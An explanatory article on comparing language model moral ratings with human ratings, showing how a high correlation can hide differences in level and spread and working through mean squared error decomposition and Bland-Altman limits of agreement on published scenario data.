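# Correlation and absolute agreement between language model and human moral ratings

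## How model and human moral ratings are compared

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will rate the morality of an action numerically if prompted. Researchers compare these ratings with the ones people give to the same actions. Some psychologists hope that a model could replace some of the participants they would otherwise have to recruit and pay, while other researchers want to know how closely a model's moral judgments follow human ones. Researchers often report the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which can exceed .9 on everyday moral scenarios.

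A correlation that high means that the acts people rate worst are generally also the ones the model rates worst. But the ratings themselves may not match, since a model that rated every act exactly one point lower than people do would still correlate perfectly with them.

### The rating task

The comparison starts with a list of short descriptions of something a person did, such as "Person X closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor could get in." This example comes from a corpus of 160 statements in *Impression formation stimuli*, which Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2022) built for research on how people judge strangers from reports of their behavior. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and showed each of them 40 statements. For each one, participants answered the question "How morally bad or good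 is the behavior described in the statement?" on a scale from −4 (very morally bad) through 0 (neutral) to 4 (very morally good). Each statement received 100 ratings.

The average of those 100 ratings is the item mean, which a comparison with a model treats as the human judgment of that item. For the elevator door, it is −2.08. No participant gave that exact rating, since the scale had only nine whole numbers. Participants also disagreed a good deal, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a single rating from the mean) of 1.64.

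A crowd reference consists of ratings from people who signed up to an online platform, even if the researchers set quotas. For example, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 727 participants, recruited with quotas to match the US population on ethnicity, gender and age. A population reference comes from a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The same paper also uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, which requires a probability sample of at least 1,000 adults from each participating country.

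### Asking a model for a number

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported the comparison that later work has debated, and its prompt shows how researchers get a rating from a model. The prompt, printed on a companion page called *gpt as participant*, begins by stating that the writer will rate each action from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). It then lists actions with their ratings: pushing an amputee in front of a train (−3.78), donating a kidney to a colleague (3.51), never learning to ride a bicycle (−0.01) and memorizing three of Shakespeare's plays (0.28). The last action has no rating, and the model supplies one by continuing the text.

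Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The examples show the model the answer format and the range of the scale without retraining it. All four numbers are item means from the corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, so the prompt gives the model people's average ratings of acts including an attempted killing and an organ donation before it rates anything. If its ratings are still too high or too low, that is despite having these human ratings as a guide. The wording also differs slightly, because the human raters judged how "morally bad or good" an act was and the prompt asks how "unethical or ethical" it is.

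A language model picks each word at random, using probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different numbers. Researchers therefore often repeat the question. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran every query ten times and took the mean. *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of how models rate words, averaged five answers per word and also collected a single answer with the randomness switched off. The average over runs is the model's item mean, which corresponds to the average over people.

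### The 2023 study

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model that is now several generations old. They took their scenarios from five published papers, including the corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, and converted the average human ratings to the scale from −4 to 4. The acts ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. They set aside 16 scenarios from the Mickelberg corpus as examples for the prompt (four appear in the prompt on the companion page), and the model rated the other 464.

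A scatter plot shows the results, with one dot per scenario. The dot's horizontal position is the human item mean and its vertical position is the model's rating, both on a scale from −4 to 4. If the model's ratings matched the human means exactly, every dot would lie on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, which need not be the diagonal. For GPT-3.5, r was .95. Older models had reached .79 on the cruder task of sorting acts into immoral or not, and GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi, a model trained specifically on crowd workers' moral judgments.

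Within the Mickelberg set, the researchers also compared the model with men, women and different age groups separately, and every correlation was above .93. These separate correlations add less than they seem to, because men and women, young and old, will rank a list that runs from attempted murder to organ donation in much the same order. A model whose ratings correlate with one group's averages will therefore correlate with the others' too.

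To check whether the model had memorized the answers, the researchers gave it the opening words of several scenarios, and it did not complete them as the originals do. For example, it completed "Person X sold their house to" with "Person Y", where the corpus has a local program for the needy. They add that the human averages, once rescaled, were unlikely to exist anywhere online in that form. The second argument is stronger, because a model may be unable to reproduce a sentence that was in its training data, and the five completions on the companion page all come from only one of the five sets.

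The companion page also lists the individual ratings, which look coarser than one would expect from the headline figure. A few values recur often, especially −2.45. The model gave −2.45 to breaking a friend's expensive vase and refusing to replace it, for which the human mean is −2.34. It gave the same rating to forgetting to turn off the bath water and flooding the house, for which the human mean is −0.41.

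Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote" and said they were not making strong claims about human-like judgment. They suggested that moral judgments may be an easy case because they depend so much on features that are plain in a text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, did damage or had a vulnerable victim. They listed some of the model's errors, such as failing to condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team and judging killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Their most important caveat was that a model can act as only a single participant. It tends to give one typical answer where human opinions vary, so it approximates averages better than it captures variation. They thought model data should shift a researcher's prior beliefs only slightly.

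Press coverage lost some of that caution. *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (Axios, 2023) reported that the responses "correlated 95%" with human ones, which is easily mistaken for agreement on 95 items out of 100. In philosophy, *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) granted that the correlations were impressive but denied that they justified replacing anyone. If a model gives a surprising rating to a new scenario, only asking people can show whether the rating reflects how they would judge it or is an error.

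The correlation held up on the original scenarios when Schröder and colleagues collected new human ratings for 30 of them and tested four models, with r between .97 and .99. They then changed the meaning of each item by altering a word or two. When cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him", the mean human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the mean rating from GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, barely changed (−3.90 to −3.82). Across the reworded items, the correlations fell to between .46 and .64. Dillion and colleagues replied that several of the new items make no sense, such as one in which Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and that anyone's ratings of those items mean little. This objection has some force for the kitten item but none for the beard item, which makes sense as reworded.

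### Order, level and spread

That dispute is about whether models rank unfamiliar items in the same order as people. Even where they do, two questions remain, and a small part of the 2023 data illustrates them. Eighteen of the 464 scenarios describe acts in war, from rescuing a child instead of firing on the enemy to executing surrendering troops. *gpt as participant* lists the human and model ratings for each, so anyone can redo the calculations.

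On these eighteen items, the model orders the acts much as people do, with r = .95, the same as for the full set. The correlation does not reflect differences in the mean or spread of the ratings, and both differ here. The human ratings average 0.0 and the model's −1.2, so the model was harsher overall. For example, throwing a grenade into a bunker to flush out enemies has a human mean of −0.21, close to neutral, and a model rating of −3.45. The model's ratings are also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 2.0 for the human item means.

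Part of a difference in level between model and human ratings can come from the question rather than the judge. The shaming of the elder, one of these war items, has a human mean of −1.48 in this set, but Schröder and colleagues found a mean of −2.94 when they asked about a "Person X" without mentioning a war. If the original raters knew they were judging a soldier and the model did not, part of the 1.2-point difference reflects missing context. In another of the five sets, no human mean is above zero, which fits a question that asked only how wrong an act was. A coach in that set who celebrates with the opposing team has a human mean of −1.8 and a model rating of 2.45. If the raters could express only degrees of wrongness, those who liked the coach's gesture could not show it in their ratings.

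### Spread between items and spread within an item

The standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.4 measure spread between items, or how far apart the item means are. The 1.64 for the elevator door measures spread within an item, or how much individual people differ about one act. For a model, spread within an item is the variation over repeated runs. Schröder and colleagues published means and standard deviations for people and for GPT-4o-mini, and a few of their original items show how the two kinds of spread differ.

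| What Person X did | People: mean | People: spread within item | GPT-4o-mini: mean | GPT-4o-mini: spread within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housed a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 1.17 | 3.89 | 0.04 |
| Always pays off debts before buying things | 2.56 | 1.46 | 3.70 | 0.14 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | −2.36 | 1.78 | −3.47 | 0.19 |
| Executed a squad of surrendering troops | −2.49 | 2.37 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
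| Blocked his wife from leaving home | −3.00 | 1.65 | −3.98 | 0.04 |

The mean ratings for the sister's children and the confined wife differ by 6.40 points for people and 7.87 for the model, so the model's item means are too far apart. The model's answers to any one item also vary far too little. Human standard deviations range from 1.0 to 2.4 across the 30 original items, while the model's are below 0.3 on all but one.

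The two errors are connected. People's ratings of the executed squad average −2.49 with a standard deviation of 2.37. Because the scale stops at −4, a spread that wide is possible only if some participants rated the act at about zero or higher, and those ratings pull the human mean toward the middle. A model that answers −4 all ten times has a mean of −4. Disagreement among people is thus one reason why human item means rarely reach the ends of the scale, while a model whose answers don't vary can reach them easily.

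Because the errors run in opposite directions, they can offset each other in the total variance, which is the variance between items plus the average variance within them. A study that pooled all the ratings and compared only total variances might find people and model nearly equal even if the model was wrong on both parts.

Variation across repeated runs also probably does not measure the same thing as disagreement among people. The one exception among the 30 items is giving a coat to someone in the cold, where GPT-4o-mini has a mean of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 2.47. Nine runs at about 3.8 and one at −4 would produce those figures, which looks more like an error in one run than a minority view. Dillion and colleagues accept that repeated sampling yields too little variety and propose asking the model directly for the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, or for the share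 of people who would choose each point on the scale. The model then estimates a population's ratings instead of simulating one of its members, so its estimate of the spread within an item no longer depends on how much its own answers vary.

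## What a correlation measures and what it leaves out

A correlation between human and model ratings misses differences in their level and spread. Thirty scenarios rated by both people and a model show why, and how much of the gap between the two sets of ratings the correlation leaves out.

### Thirty scenarios

The data come from the half of Schröder and colleagues' experiment that kept the scenarios' original meaning. They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, of whom 374 passed an attention check. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the original or the reworded scenarios, so if the two groups were about equal, roughly 187 people rated each original. Participants and GPT-4o-mini read the same instructions, which asked how unethical or ethical each act was on a scale from −4 to 4, so a difference in the question, which complicates the 2023 data, cannot explain a gap in these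 ratings. The model's prompt also included example ratings, as in the 2023 study.

The paper is a preprint, and Bielefeld University's publication record lists no later version. The paper reports the item means and a correlation of r = .99 between people and GPT-4o-mini. The other statistics below are new calculations from those means, which are rounded to two decimal places. The table lists the acts in order of people's ratings, from best to worst.

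| What Person X did | People: item mean | GPT-4o-mini: item mean |
|---|---|---|
| Housed a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |
| Tried to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair across a busy road | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| Offered to pay a bereaved friend's debts | 3.26 | 3.86 |
| Offered to help an elderly neighbor paint his house | 3.22 | 3.36 |
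| Drove an hour to take a friend to work | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Shielded a partner from falling debris | 3.12 | 4.00 |
| Gave away his coat in the cold | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| Rescued an injured kitten from a tree | 3.05 | 3.78 |
| Volunteered at a shelter for runaways | 3.01 | 3.79 |
| Missed the start of a concert to jump-start a colleague's car | 2.90 | 2.96 |
| Told a shopkeeper he had given too much change | 2.85 | 3.85 |
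| Campaigned for wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Shaved their head when a partner had cancer | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Always pays off debts before buying things | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Turned down a well-paid job at a weapons maker | 2.40 | 3.86 |
| Whipped a pony for breaking out of its pen | −1.96 | −3.58 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
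| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Executed a squad of surrendering troops | −2.49 | −4.00 |
| Took a shortcut to win a marathon | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Ate pizza off a dead body at a morgue | −2.82 | −4.00 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Blocked his wife from leaving home | −3.00 | −3.98 |
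| Spent tax money on an extension to his own home | −3.09 | −3.88 |
| Spread a false rumor about a colleague's past | −3.14 | −3.85 |
| Left children alone in a hot car for two hours | −3.35 | −3.90 |
| Shook a crying baby until it nearly died | −3.49 | −4.00 |

People's item means average 0.31 and the model's ratings average 0.16, so the levels look close. The model's ratings are about 30% more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.84 compared with 2.94 for people's item means. On a typical item, the two differ by 0.89 points on a nine-point scale.

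### How r is calculated

Calculating r starts with converting each rating to a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations the rating lies above or below the average of its own list. Housing the sister's children has a standard score of 1.07 in people's ratings and 0.99 in the model's. Multiplying the two scores for each item and averaging the 30 products gives r, which is .991 for these data.

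An item adds to r when its two ratings are both above or both below their lists' averages, and subtracts from r when one is above and the other below. r equals 1 only if every item has the same standard score in both lists. Textbooks usually write the same calculation as the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations.

Because of the first step, r cannot register a difference in level or spread. Suppose someone replaces every model rating x with a + bx, where b is positive. The average of the model's list becomes a plus b times the old average, and its standard deviation becomes b times the old one. In the standard score, a cancels in the subtraction and b cancels in the division. Every score is the same as before, and so is r. (If b is negative, r changes sign. If b is zero, all the ratings are equal and r is undefined.)

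Ratings can change drastically without changing their correlation with people's ratings. Halving each of GPT-4o-mini's ratings and subtracting 2 makes its scale run from −4 to 0. Executing the surrendering troops still gets −4, but housing the sister's children drops to just below 0. No act is now rated morally good, and the ratings are on average 2.2 points lower than people's, but the correlation is still .991.

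Researchers often want this invariance. The correlation between height and weight should not depend on whether someone measured height in inches or centimeters, and a psychologist who only needs to pick the worse of two stories can ignore the level of the ratings. But when people and a model answer the same question on the same scale, a rating of −2 is supposed to mean the same thing from either, and the correlation discards that information.

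### Dividing up the error

Unlike a correlation, the mean squared error reflects differences in level and spread. It is the average, across items, of the squared difference between the model's rating and people's. For the 30 scenarios it is 1.00.

A short calculation connects this number to r. The average of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the differences between model and people, this gives the square of the difference between the two means plus the variance of the differences. That variance is the sum of the two lists' variances minus 2r times the product of their standard deviations. Rearranging the terms gives:

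mean squared error = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + 2 × (1 − r) × (product of the standard deviations)

Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, proposed this breakdown for checking computer simulations against measurements. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) proves an equivalent form and notes that the identity needs no assumption about how the data were sampled. The identity is exact if the standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of items, n. The standard deviations above, 2.94 and 3.84, use n − 1, as is usual for samples. Dividing by n instead gives 2.89 and 3.77.

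With those values, the three terms for the 30 scenarios are:

| Term | Value | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, squared | 0.02 | 2% |
| Difference of standard deviations, squared | 0.78 | 78% |
| Imperfect correlation | 0.20 | 20% |

Only the last term involves r. If the model's ratings had correlated perfectly with people's, and each set had kept its mean and standard deviation, the mean squared error would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.81. A paper that reported only the correlation of .99 would leave out about four fifths of the squared error.

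Small differences in r can matter. The last term multiplies 1 − r by twice the product of the standard deviations, and that product is nearly 11 here because the acts range from very good to very bad. If r had been .95 instead of .99, the term would have been 1.09 and the total error would have nearly doubled. Because of the multiplication, the last term also depends on the spread of the ratings, not just on how well the model's ratings line up with people's. For the judge that calls nothing good, it is 0.10, half the value for the real model, because halving the ratings also halved their standard deviation. That judge's total error is 6.08, of which 4.98 comes from the difference in means.

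Kobayashi and Salam applied the breakdown to published comparisons of simulations with measurements, then analyzed the same comparisons by correlation and regression. The breakdown identified the comparisons with the largest deviations, while correlation and regression tended to pick out those with a low correlation or a regression line far from the line of equality. Similarly, when researchers compare several language models, the model with the highest r may not be the one whose ratings are closest to people's.

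Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, found the same separation in neural networks trained to predict a number, such as the strength of feeling in a video clip. On eight standard data sets, the correlation with the true values stopped improving early in training while the mean squared error continued to fall. They attribute this to the identity, because training can reduce the error by adjusting the mean and spread of the predictions, and neither adjustment affects r. Similarly, a new language model could rate the wheelchair and the weapons job closer to where people put them than its predecessor did, yet r might stay at .99, and a study that tracked only correlations would show no progress.

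The identity shows which components make up the error but not what caused them. *Representable but Unlearned* makes this point about the difference in means, and it also applies to the 78%. GPT-4o-mini's ratings might be too spread out because its judgments are more extreme, because it answers every time as the same person with firm opinions, or because the examples in its prompt included ratings near the ends of the scale.

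### Two clusters

Each term's share in the identity also depends on which items the researchers included. The 30 scenarios fall into two clusters, 16 moral and 14 immoral, and none has a human mean between −1.96 and 2.40. The difference between the clusters accounts for 98% of the variance in the human item means.

A model can therefore get a high correlation on these items while making very few moral distinctions. A judge that gives one number to every moral act and a lower number to every immoral one rates the shaken baby the same as the elevator door, yet its ratings correlate with people's at .992, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's .991. The two numbers could be 4 and −4, or 1 and 0, because r does not depend on the level or spread of the ratings.

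Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 scenarios correlated highly with people's, although one model used only nine different values.

Splitting the 30 scenarios by cluster changes the picture:

| Items | r | Mean squared error | From difference of means | From difference of standard deviations | From imperfect correlation |
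|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | .99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 16 moral acts | −.09 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 14 immoral acts | .56 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

Within each cluster, most of the error is a difference in level. GPT-4o-mini rates the moral acts about 0.7 points higher than people do and the immoral acts about 1.1 points lower. Over all 30 items these errors nearly cancel, so the averages of 0.31 and 0.16 are close, and the errors appear in the identity as a difference in spread instead. Level accounts for only 2% of the error in the full set because the set has a roughly even mix of moral and immoral acts, not because the model's ratings are at the right level for either kind. If all 30 acts had been immoral, the same model would have looked too harsh overall.

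A second common statistic, the coefficient of determination or R², changes even more. Computed from the model's raw ratings, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the human item means. It is .88 for the full set and −6.3 within each cluster. The negative value means that the model did worse than giving every item the human average for its cluster, with a squared error about seven times as large. *Representable but Unlearned* warns that a pooled R² need not equal any average of the R² values within groups, because pooling changes both the mean and the variance that R² uses as its baseline.

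The correlations of −.09 and .56 suggest that GPT-4o-mini is much worse at ordering acts within a cluster than at telling the two clusters apart. Its ordering of the moral acts shows no sign of matching people's. People rate housing the sister's children a full point higher than turning down the weapons job, but the model rates them 3.89 and 3.86.

### Why the correlations within clusters are hard to read

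Correlations fall when the items cover a narrow range, even if the judge is no less accurate. The model's r of −.09 is therefore not a measure of its true ability to order good acts, just as .99 is not a measure of its overall agreement with people. If a judge's ratings equaled people's item means plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, its r would be above .99 on items as varied as the full set, where the human means have a standard deviation of 2.9. On items as alike as the 16 moral acts, where the standard deviation is 0.3, its r would be about .71, because its errors would be as large as the differences between the items.

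The model's ratings vary even less than people's at the bottom of the scale. All 14 immoral acts have model means between −4 and −3.47, and three are at exactly −4, where the scale ends. If GPT-4o-mini would have rated executing the troops worse than eating off the dead body, it could not have shown the difference on this scale. The moral acts are similarly crowded, with 13 rated between 3.64 and 4. Much of the correlation in each cluster therefore depends on the few items rated differently from the rest.

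Sampling noise also lowers the correlations. Another 187 participants would have given slightly different averages, and the standard error for a typical moral act is about 0.10. The 16 averages have a standard deviation of 0.31, so roughly a tenth of the variance among them is noise. The true share is probably smaller, because everyone rated all 30 acts and a generous rater raises the averages of all the moral ones together. Even a model whose ratings matched the population averages exactly would therefore have an expected r of only about .94, or slightly more, on these items. This effect is far too small to turn a strong correlation into one of −.09.

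The model's averages also contain noise, especially for the coat, where one of the ten answers was probably reversed. That answer would have lowered the average to 3.04, within 0.05 points of the human mean, so the closest match in the table is probably an accident. Without the reversed answer, the model's rating would have been about 3.8, roughly 0.7 points above the human mean, and most of its ratings of moral acts are also too high. Leaving out the coat changes the correlation among the moral acts only from −.09 to −.06, so this error does not explain the low correlation.

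The number of items matters more. If the 16 moral acts count as a random draw from many similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from −.56 to .42. For the 14 immoral acts it runs from .05 to .84. The intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that the model ranks immoral acts better than moral ones. For moral acts, the data are compatible with no correlation between model and human ratings and with a moderate positive one. A better test would need many more acts, including some with mean human ratings around 1 or −1, and enough raters to distinguish acts that people rate almost alike.

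A narrower range of ratings may explain only a small part of a drop in correlation. On the reworded scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people was only .53. The human means had a standard deviation of 1.29, compared with 2.94 on the original scenarios, but this narrower range would have reduced r only to about .95 if the points had scattered around a straight line no more than before.

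## Mean difference and limits of agreement

Medical statisticians faced this problem with correlation before language models existed. A hospital that wants to replace an expensive instrument with a cheap one needs to know how far apart the two readings will be on the same patient. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement*, observed that many studies offered the correlation coefficient, r, as an indicator of agreement, and added, "It is no such thing." They proposed analyzing the differences between paired readings. Their approach is now standard in medicine, and Mansournia, Waters and colleagues (2021), in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms*, note that the 1986 paper has ranked 29th among the most cited papers in any field.

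### Two peak flow meters

Bland measured how fast 17 of his colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The readings correlated at .94. When he and Altman split the sample at 500 liters per minute, the correlation was .88 below that point and .90 above it. They called it absurd to conclude that the meters agreed worse in each part than in the whole. They also dismissed the significance test that usually accompanies r, since it would be amazing if two instruments built to measure the same thing were unrelated.

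Two of their examples came from other researchers' work. In one, two ways of estimating how long a pregnancy had lasted correlated at .85, but babies at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. In the other, a team compared the large and small flow meters and found a correlation of .992. When the team connected the two in series, so that the same breath passed through both, r rose to .996. They called this a material improvement, even though the original correlation was already above .99.

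For each person, the researcher subtracts one reading from the other and plots the difference against the average of the two readings. Chatfield, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *blandaltman*, describe the result as the ordinary scatter plot turned by 45 degrees and rescaled, so perfect agreement becomes a horizontal line at zero. On the ordinary plot, the dots crowd around the diagonal, and Bland and Altman's readers could easily have missed differences between readings of up to 80 liters per minute.

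The mean of the differences is the level difference, which Bland and Altman call the bias. The standard deviation of the differences, s, measures how much the gap varies from one person to the next. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean, and the two ends of that range are the limits of agreement:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × s

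The 1986 paper rounds 1.96 to 2. For the flow meters, the mean difference was −2.1 liters per minute and s was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and 75.5. The two meters agreed closely on average, but their readings for any one person could differ by nearly 80 liters per minute in either direction, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use.

The limits are estimates, and another sample would give different ones. The standard error of the mean difference is s/√n. The standard error of each limit is larger, about √(3s²/n), because a limit depends on both the estimated mean and the estimated standard deviation. In a sample of 17 people, this approximation gave a 95% confidence interval of −114 to −45 for the lower limit. Chatfield and colleagues' program uses an exact formula, which gives −124 to −53. In small samples, the approximation therefore somewhat understates how far apart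 the limits could be.

### The thirty scenarios

Applied to the item means that Schröder and colleagues published for people and GPT-4o-mini, the method gives these figures.

| Statistic (model minus people) | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.15 | −0.53 to 0.23 |
| Lower limit of agreement | −2.12 | −2.8 to −1.5 |
| Upper limit of agreement | 1.83 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

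These numbers wrongly suggest both that the model's ratings show no detectable difference in level from human ratings and that its rating of an act could be up to two points too high or too low on a scale eight points wide.

The mean difference is small only because the model's errors on immoral and moral acts have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The difference averages −1.11 for the 14 immoral acts and 0.69 for the 16 moral ones. It is negative for every immoral act, from −0.51 for shaking the baby to −1.64 for breaking the combatant's hand. Among the moral acts, only the coat has a negative difference, at −0.05.

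Bland and Altman suggest correcting a consistent bias by subtracting the mean difference from the new method's readings. Here that would add 0.15 to every model rating. The error on the immoral acts would shrink to −0.96, but the error on the moral acts would grow to 0.84, so the mean squared error would fall only from 1.00 to 0.98.

The limits have a similar defect. About 83% of the variance in the differences comes from the distance between the two groups of acts, so s mostly measures that distance and not how unpredictable the model is. The differences are also not normally distributed. Only six of the 30 lie within half a point of zero, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have about eleven there. The upper limit of 1.83 implies that the model might rate an immoral act almost two points more favorably than people do, but it did so for none of the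 14 immoral acts.

Bland and Altman accepted that a complicated pattern in the differences would distort the limits. They argued that the limits would then usually be too far apart, so a researcher who relied on them would not accept a poor method by mistake. That holds here, since all 30 differences fall well inside the limits. But limits of about two points either way don't show that, for each kind of act, nearly all the model's errors are in the same direction, so they are little help to someone who wants to know what the model gets wrong.

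### Limits that change along the scale

In the plot, the immoral acts cluster at the lower left, below the zero line, and the moral acts cluster at the upper right, above it. The correlation between difference and average is .90. A single pair of limits makes sense only if the mean and spread of the differences stay about the same over the whole range. Bland and Altman meant the plot partly as a check on this assumption, which doesn't hold here.

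Bland and Altman proposed a remedy in 1999, which Chatfield and colleagues set out step by step. A regression of the differences on the averages gives a line for the expected difference at each point of the scale. For the 30 scenarios it is:

expected difference = −0.21 + 0.27 × average

The next step is to check whether the scatter around that line changes along the scale. The researcher multiplies each point's absolute distance from the line by √(π/2) and regresses the results on the averages. The multiplication is necessary because the mean absolute value of a normal variable centered on zero is smaller than its standard deviation by that factor. In these data the mean distance from the line is 0.37 for the immoral acts and 0.38 for the moral ones, so one standard deviation, 0.46, is enough for the whole scale. The limits are then the line plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.89.

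| How the limits treat the items | Immoral acts | Moral acts |
|---|---|---|
| One pair for all 30 | −2.12 to 1.83 | −2.12 to 1.83 |
| Regression-based, at averages of −3.3 and 3.3 | −1.99 to −0.20 | −0.22 to 1.56 |
| A separate pair for each group | −1.87 to −0.36 | −0.20 to 1.59 |

The regression-based limits are less than half as far apart as the single pair, and they show the direction of the error. But they depend on a line fitted to acts at the two ends of the scale, with none near the middle. The line's predicted difference of −0.21 for a neutral act is therefore a guess.

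The line fits badly within each group. Among the immoral acts, the gap between model and human ratings shrinks as the acts get worse, from 1.62 for whipping the pony to 0.51 for the baby, whereas the line's slope implies that it grows. Among the moral acts, the difference is unrelated to the average. Giving each group its own mean difference takes the same number of parameters as the line and leaves slightly less scatter (0.42 against 0.46). Separate limits for good and bad acts therefore summarize these 30 items better. A set that included mildly good and mildly bad acts might justify a line or a curve.

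*How do I estimate limits of agreement*, a worked example on blood glucose readings, adds a squared term to the regression and finds a statistically significant improvement. It still recommends straight limits because curved ones are harder to use.

### Does the slope mean anything?

The plot shows a slope whenever the two sets of ratings differ in spread, which is one objection to it. The covariance between the difference and the average equals half the difference between the two variances, so it is zero only if the variances are equal. GPT-4o-mini's ratings have about 30% more spread than people's, and at a correlation of .99 that alone produces a slope of about 0.27.

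The slope is still informative, however. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, explain that a genuine trend makes the variances differ. A new method that reads too low at the bottom and too high at the top will have more extreme readings and therefore a larger variance. A method can also have a larger variance without any trend if it has much more measurement error, but the error in these data is too small to explain the slope. Sampling error adds about 0.01 to the variance of people's item means, which is 8.6, and variation across the model's ten runs adds about 0.02 to the model's variance of 14.7.

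The objection is a good reason not to report the correlation of .90 as a measure of the size of the problem. If the model's ratings had been only 10% more spread out than people's, the difference and the average would still have correlated at about .58, but the slope would have been only 0.10. The slope is in rating points, so readers can judge how much it matters.

### Plotting against the average or against people's ratings

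The standard plot puts the average of the two readings on the horizontal axis, since in medicine neither instrument gives the true value and the average is the best available estimate of it. A committee on blood-cell counters and a clinical chemistry textbook had recommended using the established method alone if it counts as a gold standard, and the 1995 paper was a reply to that advice. The difference (new minus standard) contains the standard reading with a minus sign, so an unusually high standard reading tends to come with a low difference. If the two methods have the same spread, the expected correlation between the difference and the standard reading is −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the methods, so a plot of one against the other slopes downward even when nothing is wrong.

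They illustrated this with 200 blood pressure readings from a finger and an arm. The finger readings were on average 4.3 mm Hg higher, with limits of agreement of −24 and 33 mm Hg. The finger and arm readings correlated at .83, so the formula predicts a spurious correlation of −.29 between the difference (finger minus arm) and the arm reading. The observed correlation was −.14, because a real upward trend offset part of the artifact. The difference correlated at .44 with the finger reading. A researcher could have reported a significant trend in either direction, depending on which reading was on the horizontal axis.

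The same three correlations for the scenarios show when the choice matters. For the scenarios, the established method is people's item means.

| Data | Difference against the established method | Difference against the average | Difference against the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure (200 readings) | −.14 | .17 | .44 |
| All 30 scenarios | .86 | .90 | .92 |
| 16 moral acts | −.75 | −.04 | .73 |
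| 14 immoral acts | −.94 | −.83 | −.25 |

For the full set, the choice of x-axis makes almost no difference. When r is .99, the artifact is only about −.07, much smaller than the real trend. But for the moral acts, the three plots would lead to three different conclusions. The formula predicts −.74 for the plot against people's ratings, close to the −.75 in the data, so by Bland and Altman's reasoning the downward slope is spurious.

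That reasoning assumes two instruments that measure the same quantity with some error, and the 1995 paper gives an expected correlation of .7 or more between them if the study covers a wide range. Among the moral acts, r is only −.09 and the model rates nearly all of them alike, so the size of its error depends on the human rating. The model is on average 1.28 points too high for the four moral acts that people rated between 2.40 and 2.60, and 0.39 too high for the five that they rated above 3.2. A plot against the average hides this pattern, which matters to a researcher who wants to predict the model's error from an act's human rating.

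Krouwer made the general case for this kind of plot after the 1995 paper appeared. The *Bland-Altman plot* page in the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, cites him for the option of plotting differences against one method when it is a reference or gold standard. Mansournia and colleagues, including Bland and Altman, replied to an earlier paper of Krouwer's that he had generalized from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation. That objection may hold in medicine, where a reference without error is rare, but it is weaker when the average human rating is by definition what the model is supposed to match and enough people have rated each act to estimate it precisely.

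The same reply rebuts another critic, Hopkins, who had recommended regression instead of the plot. Its authors say he misused their method by applying it to validate a model, which is a different task from checking whether two methods agree. Both tasks come up with language models. A researcher who wants to use a model's ratings unchanged in place of people's is comparing methods, while one who plans to adjust the ratings first is predicting human ratings and needs a regression.

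### The ends of the scale

On a fixed scale, the average of two ratings limits how much they can differ. If two ratings between −4 and 4 have an average of −3.7, they can differ by at most 0.6, because neither can be below −4. In general, the largest possible difference is twice the distance from the average to the nearer end of the scale. On a plot of difference against average, all possible points lie inside a diamond whose left and right corners are at −4 and 4.

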